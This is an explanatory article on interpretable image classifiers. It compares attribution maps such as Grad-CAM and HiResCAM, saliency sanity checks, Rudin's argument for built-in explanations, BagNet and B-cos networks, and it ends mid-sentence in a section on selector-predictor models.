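# Image classifiers built to be interpretable, and what their explanations should show

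## What it means to explain an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the species of a bird or the type of a skin lesion. Nearly all current classifiers are deep neural networks. They learn millions of numerical weights from labelled examples, and nobody can tell by reading the weights why a photograph got its label. Researchers have tried to supply the reason either by computing an explanation for an existing network or by building a network in which the explanation is part of the calculation.

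### From pixels to a class

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size, has about 150,000 numbers. The backbone, the largest part of the classifier, turns them into a much coarser grid. In a convolutional network, each layer slides small learned filters over the previous layer's output, and the grid shrinks over successive layers. VGG-16, an older network still used in many experiments, ends up with 14 × 14 cells.

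Each cell holds a feature vector, a list of several hundred numbers. The numbers at one position in that list, taken across all the cells, form a feature map. This is a tiny picture of where the network detected one learned pattern. A cell's receptive field, the part of the photograph that can influence its feature vector, is usually much larger than the patch the cell sits over.

After the backbone, the simplest version of the network averages each feature map down to one number and takes a weighted sum of these numbers for each class. This sum is the class's raw score, or logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the network predicts the class with the highest probability. A patient person could check these steps by hand, so nearly all of the difficulty in explaining the classifier is in the backbone.

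CUB, the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset, has 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Its annotations mark body parts and attributes, so it is well suited to testing explanations about parts. ImageNet is far larger and more varied, and its usual version has 1,000 classes.

### Attribution maps and Grad-CAM

The most familiar kind of explanation is the attribution map, also called a heat map or saliency map, a picture that assigns each pixel or region a share of the model's score. A standard example is Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced for convolutional networks of almost any design.

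The method starts from the logit $y^c$ of some class $c$. For every cell $(i,j)$ of every feature map $A^k$ in the last convolutional layer, it computes the gradient: how much the logit would change if the value in that cell changed slightly. It then averages the gradient over the $Z$ cells, which leaves one weight per feature map:

$$w^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\,\partial y^c / \partial A^k_{ij}$$

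Finally it adds up the feature maps with these weights:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w^c_k A^k\Big)$$

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, so only evidence for the class remains. For VGG-16, the result is a grid of 14 × 14 cells. Software stretches this grid to the size of the photograph and overlays it in colour, which is why Grad-CAM pictures look like soft blobs.

None of this requires changing the network. An earlier method, class activation mapping (CAM), worked only for networks that end in the averaging step described above, and others had to be rebuilt and retrained. Selvaraju and colleagues found that the CAM version of VGG-16 got 33.40% of the ImageNet validation images wrong, against 30.38% for the original.

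Grad-CAM is convenient, but it can present evidence against a class as evidence for it. In *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, Draelos and Carin (2020) traced this problem to the averaging of the gradient. Suppose a feature map has two cells that both hold the value 2, and the logit depends on the first with weight 3 and on the second with weight −1. Their contributions are 6 and −2. Grad-CAM averages the two weights to 1 and gives each cell a 2, so the second cell looks like evidence for the class even though it lowered the logit. Their alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each cell by its own gradient before adding across feature maps. They proved that HiResCAM reproduces exactly the terms that make up the logit if one fully connected layer (a separate weight for every cell of every feature map) follows the last convolutional layer.

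In a network that ends in average pooling and one linear layer, all cells of a feature map share the same weight. Grad-CAM therefore loses nothing by averaging the gradients across cells, and CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same picture. So whether a Grad-CAM map accurately shows the last step depends on the network.

### Post-hoc and built-in explanations

Grad-CAM is a post-hoc explanation, meaning that a separate method computes it for a trained model. A built-in explanation consists of quantities that the classifier itself uses to make its prediction. The second kind has many names, and Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, list "ante-hoc", "inherently interpretable" and "explainable-by-design" as synonyms. They sort the designs by the form of the explanation: attributions to parts of the input, transparent functions,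 human-readable concepts, comparisons with stored prototypes, and logical rules.

The border between built-in and post-hoc explanations is not always sharp. On a network with average pooling, the Grad-CAM map before the ReLU step consists, up to a constant factor, of the terms that the network adds up to get its logit. The map can therefore reasonably be called a built-in explanation of the last step, even if nobody designed the network to be interpretable.

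### Faithful and plausible

An explanation can be unfaithful or implausible, and the two failures are unrelated. Faithfulness is how far an explanation reflects what the model does, though a formal definition is harder to find. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) makes this distinction for language models, but it is now used well beyond them.

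A well-known experiment with huskies shows that a faithful explanation of a classifier can look wrong to a person. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced the post-hoc method LIME, describes a classifier deliberately trained badly to tell wolves from huskies. Its 20 training photographs were chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like, so it labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A faithful attribution map for that photograph marks the snow, even though a false one marking the muzzle and ears would look more sensible.

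The experimenters showed ten predictions, including the snowy husky, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten students trusted the classifier to work in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow or background as something it might be using. After they saw LIME's explanations of the same images, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. The change is large, but some of it may come from the second look, because no control group saw the images again without explanations.

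Jacovi and Goldberg would not accept this type of result as proof of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because the odd explanations would warn them of errors, yet every explanation would be false. The husky case avoids this problem because the experimenters had planted the rule and could check the explanations against it. Nobody knows the rule an ordinary classifier uses, so its explanations can't be checked this way.

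### The randomisation test

By 2018 there were many ways to draw an attribution map, and people often chose between them by visual appeal. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a check that needs no human judge. They took Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and replaced its learned weights with random numbers in 17 stages, starting at the logits and working down until all of them were replaced. At each stage they redrew the maps and compared them with the originals. If a map depends on what the network has learned, it should change greatly as the weights are replaced.

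The plain gradient map, which shows how sensitive the logit is to each pixel, changed greatly, and Grad-CAM's map changed too. Guided Backpropagation hardly changed. This method also carries the gradient back to the pixels, but it discards negative values at every ReLU on the way, and the resulting pictures are crisp and attractive. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies those pictures by the Grad-CAM map, was just as stable.

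Integrated Gradients and gradient × input were harder to judge. Both multiply gradients by pixel values, and in their maps for a photograph of a junco, the bird's outline stayed visible after several stages of randomisation. But the signs of the values were scrambled almost at once. The maps still correlated with the original when the comparison ignored signs, but not when it took them into account.

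In a second experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained new networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images, yet Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence. The paper also shows that some of the maps look strikingly like the output of an edge detector, which involves no model. This suggests that much of what makes those maps convincing comes from the image itself.

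The test became popular, and objections followed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome depends on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed when the images contained several objects and only one determined the label. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) adds that maps of pure noise get excellent scores, because two random maps don't resemble each other. It also points out that randomizing the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers barely respond to the surface of a lake, a faithful map should leave the lake unmarked both before and after randomization. In the paper's own tests, which replaced image regions with blurred copies and measured the effect on the classifier's score, Guided Backpropagation did better than the plain gradient.

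The problem persists in newer networks. *Playing the network backward* (2026) repeats the test on networks including a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and exchanges information between all of them. After full randomisation, one of the paper's own maps kept a rank correlation of about 0.45 with the original, the highest of the methods compared. The method traces the score back to the pixels along routes through the network. The paper found that these routes had changed about as much as in a fully random network, so the insensitivity arose when the method compressed them into a picture.

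A map that stays the same when the network loses all its learned weights is a poor guide to what the network learned. But a map may also change just because it is noisy, and the amount of change is a bad way to rank methods. Recent work such as *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) therefore treats this test as one diagnostic among several.

### Rudin's argument for built-in explanations

If post-hoc explanations are this hard to check, one response is to stop relying on them. Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gave the best-known version of that response. A black box, in her usage, is a model that is either too complicated for anyone to comprehend or secret. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

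1. A separate explanation of a black box must differ from it somewhere. If it never did, it could replace the black box.
2. Even an explanation that reproduces the predictions may rest on different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists approximated it with a formula that included race, although COMPAS may use only things that correlate with race, such as age and criminal history.
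3. An explanation can be correct as far as it goes and still omit too much to be of use.
4. In decisions about bail or medical treatment, errors and gaps of these kinds can do serious harm.
5. For most such decisions an interpretable model of about the same accuracy can be built.

Therefore, people who make high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes.

Most of the dispute has been about the fifth premise. Selvaraju and colleagues assumed a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability and offered Grad-CAM as a way to avoid it. Rudin calls it a myth that this trade-off is necessary. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which takes more than 130 factors. She also argues more generally that a finite dataset usually permits many models of nearly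 equal accuracy, and that if that set of models is large and varied, it probably includes a simple one. She acknowledges that this is a conjecture about how often such sets are large.

The third premise carries over most directly to images. Rudin shows attribution maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The two maps look essentially the same, so a map of where the evidence lies doesn't show how the network used that evidence.

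The first two premises need adjusting for attribution maps, which make no predictions and so cannot disagree with the model's predictions as a substitute formula can. Adebayo and colleagues and Draelos and Carin found that these maps can instead fail by depending too little on the model's weights or by colouring the wrong parts of the image. HiResCAM is a partial exception to the first premise because it is a post-hoc method that is exact about one step of the calculation, though Rudin could fairly answer that this step was already interpretable. The fourth premise depends on the use, since it applies to X-rays but hardly at all to identifying sparrows.

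The fifth premise is the weakest for images. Rudin's evidence comes mostly from tables whose columns already mean something, like age or number of arrests, whereas a single pixel means nothing by itself. She grants that deep learning has brought major gains in vision, that a model that uses only a few pixels makes no sense, and that interpretability has no clear definition for images. She therefore claims only that *some* forms of interpretability can be added without losing accuracy. Her example is a network that compares parts of a bird with stored parts of training images and was, at the time, about as accurate as the ordinary networks it was based on.

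Later evidence tends to support the modest claim. According to *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical imaging, several studies report prototype models that match black boxes on their benchmarks, though they need more complicated architectures and training. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) reports no correlation between how well people could understand a network's features and how well the network performed, based on six vision transformers and more than 15,000 human responses. Six networks are a small sample for ruling out a correlation, but the result gives no sign that better networks have to be harder to understand.

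Jacovi and Goldberg argue that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" should be tested by the same standards as a post-hoc method. They cite attention, the weights that set how much each part of the input counts in some networks, as a cautionary example. Researchers regarded these weights as a built-in explanation until several studies cast doubt on their faithfulness.

Rudin's bird network shows where such doubts can arise. It computes each class score as a weighted sum of similarities to stored parts, and a person can check the addition. But the similarities are between feature vectors from a deep backbone that is as hard to interpret as any other. Every design with a built-in explanation covers some of the steps between the pixels and the class and leaves others opaque, so it matters which steps it covers.

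## Classifiers whose score is a sum over the image

An ordinary network with average pooling computes each logit as a sum with one term for each cell of its final feature grid. But a cell's receptive field can cover most of the photograph, so a large term in the top left cell does not mean that the evidence is in the top left corner. BagNet shrinks the receptive field so that each term depends only on a small patch. B-cos networks keep large receptive fields but change the arithmetic in every layer so that each logit equals a weighted sum of the pixel values.

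### BagNet: one score per patch

To build BagNet, Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, took ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, and replaced most of its 3 × 3 filters with 1 × 1 filters. A 1 × 1 filter combines the numbers within one cell and ignores the neighbouring cells, so it doesn't widen the receptive field. Each feature vector in the last grid then depends on a square patch that is 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, depending on the version. A linear classifier scores every patch for every class, and the logit of class $c$ is the average of these scores:

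$$y^c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N} w_c^\top f(x_p)$$

Here $x_p$ is one of the $N$ overlapping patches, $f(x_p)$ is its feature vector of 2,048 numbers, and $w_c$ holds the weights for class $c$. The attribution map displays the terms of this sum. The name comes from the older "bag of features" classifiers, which counted local patterns in an image and ignored their positions.

BagNet does surprisingly well on ImageNet, given how little each patch contains. With 33-pixel patches, its five highest-scoring classes included the correct one for 87.6% of images. With 17-pixel patches, the figure was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet, the network that started the deep learning boom in computer vision.

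The price is that BagNet can't use the arrangement of parts. Brendel and Bethge point out that an image of five loose wheels would carry more evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle, because the frame and saddle make no difference to what a wheel is worth. In exchange, the effects of separate changes add up exactly. If $\delta_1, \delta_2, \ldots$ are changes to parts of the image that lie more than one patch width apart, then

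$$y^c(x) - y^c\Big(x+\sum_i \delta_i\Big) = \sum_i \big[\,y^c(x) - y^c(x+\delta_i)\,\big]$$

So the effect of covering up one part of the image does not depend on what is in the distant parts.

BagNet is also slower than ResNet-50, at about 155 images per second against 570, because it shrinks its grids less from layer to layer. The loss of accuracy varies a lot between tasks. In *SIC*, Wolf, Kavak and colleagues (2025) trained the 17-pixel version on photographs of dog breeds, where it got 62.3% right against 87.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50. On chest X-rays the gap was only about two points (77.7% against 79.8% for a different ordinary network). Telling breeds apart may depend more on proportions and other features that don't fit in a 17-pixel square.

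Small patches make it easy to look for unexpected features that a network relies on. Brendel and Bethge searched the whole ImageNet validation set for the patches with the highest score for each class. For the tench, a large fish, many of these patches showed fingers against a greenish background, because anglers often pose with their catch. Text on the cover was the main evidence for "book jacket", which explains why the network confused book jackets with printed T-shirts. In one image, cucumber pieces with apple-like edges led BagNet to label a cleaver as a Granny Smith apple.

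Ordinary networks may classify images partly as BagNet does. Brendel and Bethge covered the 100 small squares that a map ranked highest and measured the remaining probability of the predicted class. For ResNet-50, BagNet's maps lowered it to between 0.26 and 0.29, while the best of four post-hoc methods, which had access to ResNet-50 itself, lowered it only to 0.38. Maps from a different network were thus better at finding the regions that affected ResNet-50's prediction. But the deeper networks in the study showed stronger interactions between distant parts of the image, which BagNet's design rules out.

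BagNet's sum shows how much each patch contributes to the class score, but not how the deep network turns the patch's pixels into that contribution. Brendel and Bethge use "interpretability" only for the way evidence from patches combines into a decision. Within that limit, BagNet offers a strong guarantee. Its features have also served as the backbone of models that predict named concepts.

### Every ReLU network is already a weighted sum

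There is a way to get from the logit to single pixels without restricting the receptive field. Take a network in which each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and then applies ReLU, and leave out the bias terms (constants that a layer adds whatever the input is). For one particular image, applying ReLU amounts to multiplying each number by 1 or 0. If $D_j(x)$ is the diagonal matrix of these ones and zeros in layer $j$, the whole network becomes a product of matrices:

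$$f(x) = W_L\,D_{L-1}(x)\,W_{L-1}\cdots D_1(x)\,W_1\,x = W(x)\,x$$

*B-cos GNNs* (Groß, Solanki and Wolf, 2026) defines a function as dynamically linear if it can be written as $W(x)x$, where the weights $W(x)$ depend only on the input and the model's parameters. The weights differ from image to image, but for each image the product equals the output exactly. For a ReLU network, the row of $W(x)$ for a class is the gradient of that class's logit. Multiplying each entry of this row by the matching pixel value gives the gradient × input map, whose entries add up exactly to the logit.

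The map looks like noise, partly because a classifier's weights have to cancel out distractions as well as pick up the object. Suppose one pixel contains the brightness of the object plus that of the background, and a second contains only the background. The best way to isolate the object is to subtract the second pixel from the first, with weights of 1 and −1. The second pixel then gets as large a weight as the first, although by itself it holds no information about the object. A photograph requires thousands of such corrections, and nothing in ordinary training makes the weights resemble what is in the picture.

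Most networks also have bias terms, which change the equation to $f(x) = W(x)x + b(x)$. The pixel contributions then no longer add up to the logit, because they leave out $b(x)$.

### The B-cos transform

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, kept the idea of an exact sum and changed the network so that its weights would be easier to read. Their starting point was the basic operation of a neural network, the dot product of a weight vector $w$ and an input $x$. It equals the product of the two lengths and the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

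$$w^\top x = \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert\,\cos(x,w)$$

The B-cos transform makes two changes. It rescales the weight vector to length 1, written $\hat w$, and it raises the size of the cosine to a power $B$ while keeping its sign:

$$\text{B-cos}(x;w) = \lVert x\rVert\,|\cos(x,\hat w)|^{B}\,\operatorname{sgn}\big(\cos(x,\hat w)\big)$$

A cosine is at most 1, so the output is at most $\lVert x\rVert$, and it reaches this bound only when the weights point in the same direction as the input. To raise its output, a B-cos unit has to turn its weights towards the input, whereas a unit in an ordinary network can make its weights longer.

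The exponent $B$ controls how much a unit's output falls when its input matches its weights poorly. With $B=1$, the transform is an ordinary dot product with a weight vector of length 1, and a cosine of 0.5 gives half of the maximum output. With $B=2$, the usual choice, the same cosine gives a quarter, and a cosine of 0.1 gives a hundredth. Böhle and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem in which a unit must separate one cluster of points from another. The best weights of a linear classifier change when the second cluster moves, even if the first does not. With a high $B$, the best weights point at the first cluster in both cases, so they describe the class itself and not just its difference from the alternative.

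To see how layers combine, take one factor of the cosine out of the power and put it back into the dot product:

$$\text{B-cos}(x;w) = |\cos(x,\hat w)|^{B-1}\;\hat w^\top x$$

This is an ordinary weighted sum, multiplied by a scaling factor that depends on the input. For a layer with many units, one can multiply each row of the weight matrix by its own scaling factor. The result is a matrix $\tilde W_j(a_j)$, where $a_j$ is the input to layer $j$. A network of $L$ layers then computes

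$$f(x) = \tilde W_L(a_L)\,\tilde W_{L-1}(a_{L-1})\cdots\tilde W_1(x)\,x = W_{1\to L}(x)\,x$$

Multiplying all these matrices gives a single matrix with one row per class. A pixel's contribution to a class is its value times its weight in that class's row, summed over its colour channels. Computing the whole map takes one forward and one backward pass. With $B$ above 1, the scaling factors make each layer nonlinear, so the network does not need ReLU. The same calculation works for any unit in the network, which is why later designs use B-cos layers to trace stored prototypes or learned concepts back to the pixels.

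Böhle and colleagues trained the network with a loss that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and rewards a large logit for the correct class. The network can reach its largest possible output only if every unit in every layer reaches its own maximum, so training pushes the weights in each layer to align with inputs typical of a class. This argument shows that training favours alignment, but not how closely the weights will align.

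Finally, B-cos networks use a new colour encoding that stores each pixel as six numbers, $[r, g, b, 1-r, 1-g, 1-b]$. In the usual encoding, a black pixel is (0, 0, 0), so it could never contribute to a sum of this kind, because zero times any weight is zero. The new encoding also gives every colour its own direction. Dark grey and light grey point in the same direction in three channels and differ only in length, but in six channels they point in different directions. Since the weights align with directions, one can translate the weights at each pixel back into a colour.

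For a photograph of an owl, the weights for the owl class, drawn as a picture, look like a cut-out of the owl, although nothing is copied from the original photograph. The drawing procedure shows only the pixels with a positive total contribution, and it sets their colour and opacity from the weights, not from the contributions. The coloured picture therefore shows only part of the explanation, and the numbers that add up to the logit are in the contribution map.

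### Accuracy, and the trouble with biases

The 2022 networks had neither ReLU nor batch normalisation (layers that rescale features to a standard range), and each unit took the larger of two B-cos transforms. On ImageNet, a B-cos version of DenseNet-121 classified 73.3% of the images correctly, compared with 74.4% for the ordinary network. Longer training closed the gap. Using two transforms per unit doubled the number of parameters from 7.9 million to 15.8 million, but a B-cos version of about the original size reached 73.2%. Training and running the B-cos networks took up to 60% longer.

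In *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023), Böhle, Singh and colleagues restored normalisation without its bias terms and tested a much wider range of networks. Under a standard training schedule, the convolutional B-cos networks lost between 0.2 and 2.0 points of accuracy, with ResNet-50 reaching 75.9%. Losses were larger for newer designs whose accuracy depends heavily on careful tuning, such as ConvNeXt-Tiny (77.5%, a loss of 5.0 points). Among vision transformers, the smallest lost 10.3 points and the largest 0.7.

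Removing the biases mattered a great deal. The 2023 paper includes small networks that kept their bias terms. In some of them, these terms made up most of the difference between the two highest-scoring classes, so a map of pixel contributions would have left out most of the reason one class beat the other. The maps for the vision transformers still leave out the contribution of the learned numbers added to each patch to mark its position.

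The problem is visible in image generation. *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (Bernold, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) presents a B-cos version of a text-to-image generator that keeps some bias terms. Because the generator's output is a picture, the researchers could redraw it from the weighted sum. The redrawn picture was noticeably darker than the real output, but a correction based on the six-channel encoding brought the two close together.

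A network without bias terms can still learn to produce a bias. Böhle and colleagues found that a B-cos ResNet-18 used the edge of the image, which is always present, to add a large positive amount to every class score. It then used features of the object to lower the scores of the wrong classes. The maps for all images therefore highlighted the edge, which accurately reflected the calculation but didn't show why the network had chosen one class over another. Subtracting the average map over all classes made the object visible again. The researchers eventually changed the training targets so that training put less pressure on the network to push the scores of wrong classes far below zero, and the new maps focused on the objects.

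### The grid pointing test

The B-cos papers compare maps quantitatively with the grid pointing game. The experimenters collect images that the network classifies correctly and with high confidence, arrange nine of them, all from different classes, in a 3 × 3 grid, and feed the grid to the network as one large image. For each of the nine classes, they compute a map and measure what share of its positive attribution falls in the correct cell. A map that spreads its attribution evenly scores 11%, and a perfect one scores 100%. Each reported score is an average over 500 grids. Vision transformers perform poorly on these collages, so for them the 2023 paper used 2 × 2 grids and applied the network to one window at a time.

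The B-cos version of ResNet-50 scored 90.2%. Integrated Gradients scored 57.5% on the same B-cos network and 26.9% on an ordinary ResNet-50. The other convolutional networks showed a similar pattern. Grad-CAM also did well, though its maps were much coarser. On the small CIFAR-10 images, raising $B$ from 1 to 2.5 improved localisation considerably and lowered accuracy by about one point, from 93.5% to 92.4%.

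These large differences show that the maps separate the evidence for one class from the evidence for another. Ordinary maps often fail to do this, as Rudin's example of the husky and the flute showed. But the test assumes that all the evidence for a class lies in its own cell. If the network takes some evidence from a neighbouring photograph, a faithful map loses points for showing it, as Böhle and colleagues acknowledge. The test also ignores how the map distributes evidence within a cell, so a method that coloured the correct cell uniformly would get a perfect score without identifying any feature of the animal in it.

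### Converting a trained network

Training a B-cos network from scratch makes no use of the training already done on existing networks. In *B-cosification*, Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) therefore looked for a way to convert a trained network. They noticed that an ordinary ReLU network is very nearly a B-cos network with $B=1$ and bias terms. The only difference is that its first layer expects three colour channels instead of six. After the usual centring of the pixel values, the three extra channels are the negatives of the first three, so one can halve the old weights, apply them to the first three channels and apply their negatives to the other three without changing the output.

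The next step does change the network, by setting $B$ to 2, deleting the biases and training further until its accuracy recovers. More gradual schedules had no clear advantage. For ResNet-18, removing the biases raised the grid score from 47.2% to 87.6%, while the unconverted network scored 21.4%. The table gives ImageNet accuracies for some of the twelve networks. The speed-up is relative to training a B-cos network from scratch to the same accuracy, so it doesn't count the time spent on the original training.

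| Network | Ordinary | B-cos from scratch | Converted | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 68.7% | 71.5% | 3.1× |
| ResNet-50, older weights | 76.1% | 75.9% | 76.5% | 2.0× |
| ResNet-50, newer weights | 80.9% | 75.9% | 77.3% | 9.0× |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.6% | 76.3% | 5.0× |
| Vision transformer, tiny | 70.3% | 60.0% | 69.3% | 9.0× |
| Vision transformer, base | 75.3% | 74.4% | 75.3% | 1.6× |
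| Large transformer with convolutional first layers | 77.9% | 77.8% | 77.1% | none |

On average, the converted networks were 2.5 points more accurate than B-cos networks trained from scratch and matched their accuracy 5.2 times faster. Five of the twelve were also more accurate than the ordinary networks they came from, though some of that gain may be due to the extra training. But conversion lowered the newer ResNet-50's accuracy by 3.6 points, and the 2023 paper had already reached 79.5% by training a B-cos ResNet-50 from scratch for much longer.

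Conversion also removes the strict limit on each unit's output, because the converted networks don't rescale their weights to length 1 and their normalisation layers can stretch the output to any size. Their maps are still as well localised as those of the original B-cos networks, so the localisation seems to come mostly from the exponent and the missing biases rather than from the bound.

Arya and colleagues also converted CLIP, a large model that measures how well an image matches a text. They trained the converted version to reproduce the original's image features, using far less data than CLIP had needed. It came fairly close to the original in classifying kinds of images it had not specifically trained on. A map could now show which pixels raised the match with a prompt such as "A photo of a cow." These maps were rather diffuse, but giving more weight to the parts of the image whose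 features best matched the prompt made them much sharper. CLIP doesn't use that weighting to compute its score, so the sharper maps explain a slightly different quantity.

In *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks*, Arya, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025) found a grid pattern all over the B-cos maps of chest X-rays. It arises where a layer shrinks its grid by keeping only every second value. Fine detail that the coarser grid can't represent then turns into a false regular pattern, like the ripples in a photograph of a striped shirt. The pattern is part of the network's real calculation, so a faithful map has to contain it. Arya and colleagues removed it by smoothing the features before each reduction. The cleaner maps are easier to read, but the evidence for better localisation is mixed. For a ResNet-50 that detects pneumonia, the overlap between the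 maps and the boxes that mark the disease roughly doubled, from 4.7% to about 10%, which is still low. The share of positive evidence inside the boxes fell slightly, from 24% to between 20% and 21%.

### What an exact sum leaves open

All of this relies on the contributions adding up to the logit. A single B-cos unit with two inputs is enough to show how useful this property is.

Let $B=2$, with input $x=(3,4)$ and weights $w=(1,0)$. The length of $x$ is 5, and the cosine of the angle between $x$ and $w$ is $3/5 = 0.6$, so the output is $5 \times 0.6^2 = 1.8$. The scaling factor is also 0.6, so $W(x) = (0.6,\,0)$, and the contributions are $0.6 \times 3 = 1.8$ and $0 \times 4 = 0$. They add up to the output. According to this explanation, the second input contributed nothing.

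Setting the second input to zero gives $(3,0)$, which has length 3 and points in the same direction as the weights, so the cosine is 1 and the output rises to 3. The second input had been lowering the output by 1.2, because a large second input turns $x$ away from $w$ and so reduces the scaling factor. The explanation treats that factor as a fixed number, so it doesn't show this effect.

There are also other ways to divide up the 1.8. For any single output one can choose the weights

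$$W(x) = \frac{f(x)\,x^\top}{\lVert x\rVert^2}$$

and since $x^\top x = \lVert x\rVert^2$, multiplying by $x$ gives back $f(x)$ exactly. In the example, the contributions are now $1.8 \times 9/25 = 0.648$ and $1.8 \times 16/25 = 1.152$, so the input that had contributed nothing gets almost two thirds of the credit. A third division comes from the gradient. Doubling all the inputs of a B-cos unit doubles its output, and for any smooth function with this property gradient × input adds up exactly. Here it gives 2.952 and −1.152.

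| Choice of weights | First input | Second input | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos weights | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Proportional weights, $f(x)x^\top/\lVert x\rVert^2$ | 0.648 | 1.152 | 1.8 |
| Gradient | 2.952 | −1.152 | 1.8 |

All three are exact, but one shows the second input doing nothing, one shows it helping and one shows it hurting. Larger inputs leave even more freedom in choosing the weights. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels in six channels has 301,056 numbers, so the weights can change in 301,055 independent directions without changing the sum. Dynamic linearity, as Groß and colleagues define it, therefore rules out almost nothing by itself. The proportional weights show that any logit has this property if it is zero when the input is zero.

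An exact sum shows that no part of the score is missing, which Grad-CAM does not guarantee for most networks. With B-cos weights, the contributions also come from the network's own calculation. But an exact sum does not show that a pixel with a large contribution caused the score, that removing the pixel would lower the score by that amount, or that a pixel with no contribution was irrelevant. The same caution applies to B-cos transformers, because the explanation again treats the attention weights as fixed even though they depend on the whole image.

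BagNet's sum is stronger because each term depends on only one patch. Changing a distant part of the image can't alter a patch's score, whereas in the example above the first input's contribution rose from 1.8 to 3 when only the second input changed. Wolf and colleagues compared both designs on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds with removable parts. One FunnyBirds score measures how well the importance a map gives each part matches the effect of deleting that part. BagNet scored 0.76 and the B-cos network 0.69, a smaller gap than the theoretical difference would suggest.

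### Two replies

Wolf and colleagues defend B-cos explanations by arguing, in an appendix, that B-cos maps satisfy six axioms that the inventors of Integrated Gradients proposed for attribution methods. Their proof assumes that $W(x)$ stays fixed while one explains a given image. They state this assumption explicitly and justify it by saying that they aim to explain one output with the weights that apply at that point.

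But the proof depends almost entirely on the assumption. One of the axioms, sensitivity, requires that an input get some attribution if changing it alone changes the output. In the example, changing the second input from 4 to 0 changes the output from 1.8 to 3, yet that input gets zero attribution before and after. The axiom therefore fails for the unit itself. It holds for the frozen weights $(0.6,\,0)$ only because their weighted sum would have stayed at 1.8. The proof covers a linear function that agrees with the network on one image, and doesn't establish what the network does when the image changes.

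The other reply, from Groß and colleagues, is better. They accept that ReLU networks allow a similar rewriting but argue that B-cos weights have a meaning "beyond formal exactness" because training aligns them with the input. The example supports their argument, since the three divisions disagree because its weights are badly aligned with the input. If $w$ points in the same direction as $x$, so that $w=(0.6,\,0.8)$, the output is 5, and all three divisions give contributions of 1.8 and 3.2. Removing either input now lowers the output, by 2.44 and 3.92 respectively. These drops still don't equal the contributions, but have the right sign and order.

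The case for B-cos maps therefore depends on how well the weights in real networks align with their inputs. *B-cos LM* (2025) reports direct measurements for language models, across 100 texts and all of the network's B-cos layers. A higher $B$ generally improved alignment. At $B=2.5$, however, some pairs of weights and inputs were very poorly aligned, possibly because weights that specialise in one pattern fit other inputs badly. Alignment in a deep network thus varies, and it can be weak exactly where the scaling factors matter most.

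There is also some indirect evidence from images. Gradient × input is an exact sum for the plain B-cos networks of 2022 as well, and Böhle and colleagues included it in their grid pointing tests. The B-cos weights localised the classes better on the same networks. This test result is a good reason to prefer the B-cos weights, but exactness is not, since both methods give an exact sum.

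## Classifiers that predict only from the region they show

Even when a classifier's score is an exact sum over the pixels, a pixel that contributes nothing to the sum may still have affected the result. A stricter design hides part of the image before classifying it. One network, the selector, receives the whole image and chooses a region. A second network, the predictor, picks the class with everything outside that region covered. The region serves as the explanation, and unlike BagNet's fixed square patches, it can have any size and shape.

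### Training the selector and the predictor

Let $s$ be a mask with a 1 for each visible pixel and a 0 for each hidden one, and let $m(x,s)$ be the masked image. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, give a general training objective for such systems. Written as a loss, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim q_{\text{sel}}(s\mid x)}\Big[-\log q_{\text{pred}}\big(y\mid m(x,s)\big)+\lambda R(s)\Big]$$

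The first term is small when the predictor gives the correct class $y$ a high probability. $R(s)$ measures the size of the region, for example by counting visible pixels, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each one. Without this penalty, the objective would not reward the selector for hiding anything.

A yes-or-no choice is hard to train because a slight change in the selector's weights usually leaves the mask exactly as it was, so the gradient is zero. The score-function method gets around this by drawing random masks from the selector's probabilities and making the masks with a low loss more likely. If $\ell(s)$ is the loss for mask $s$ and $\beta$ stands for the selector's weights, then

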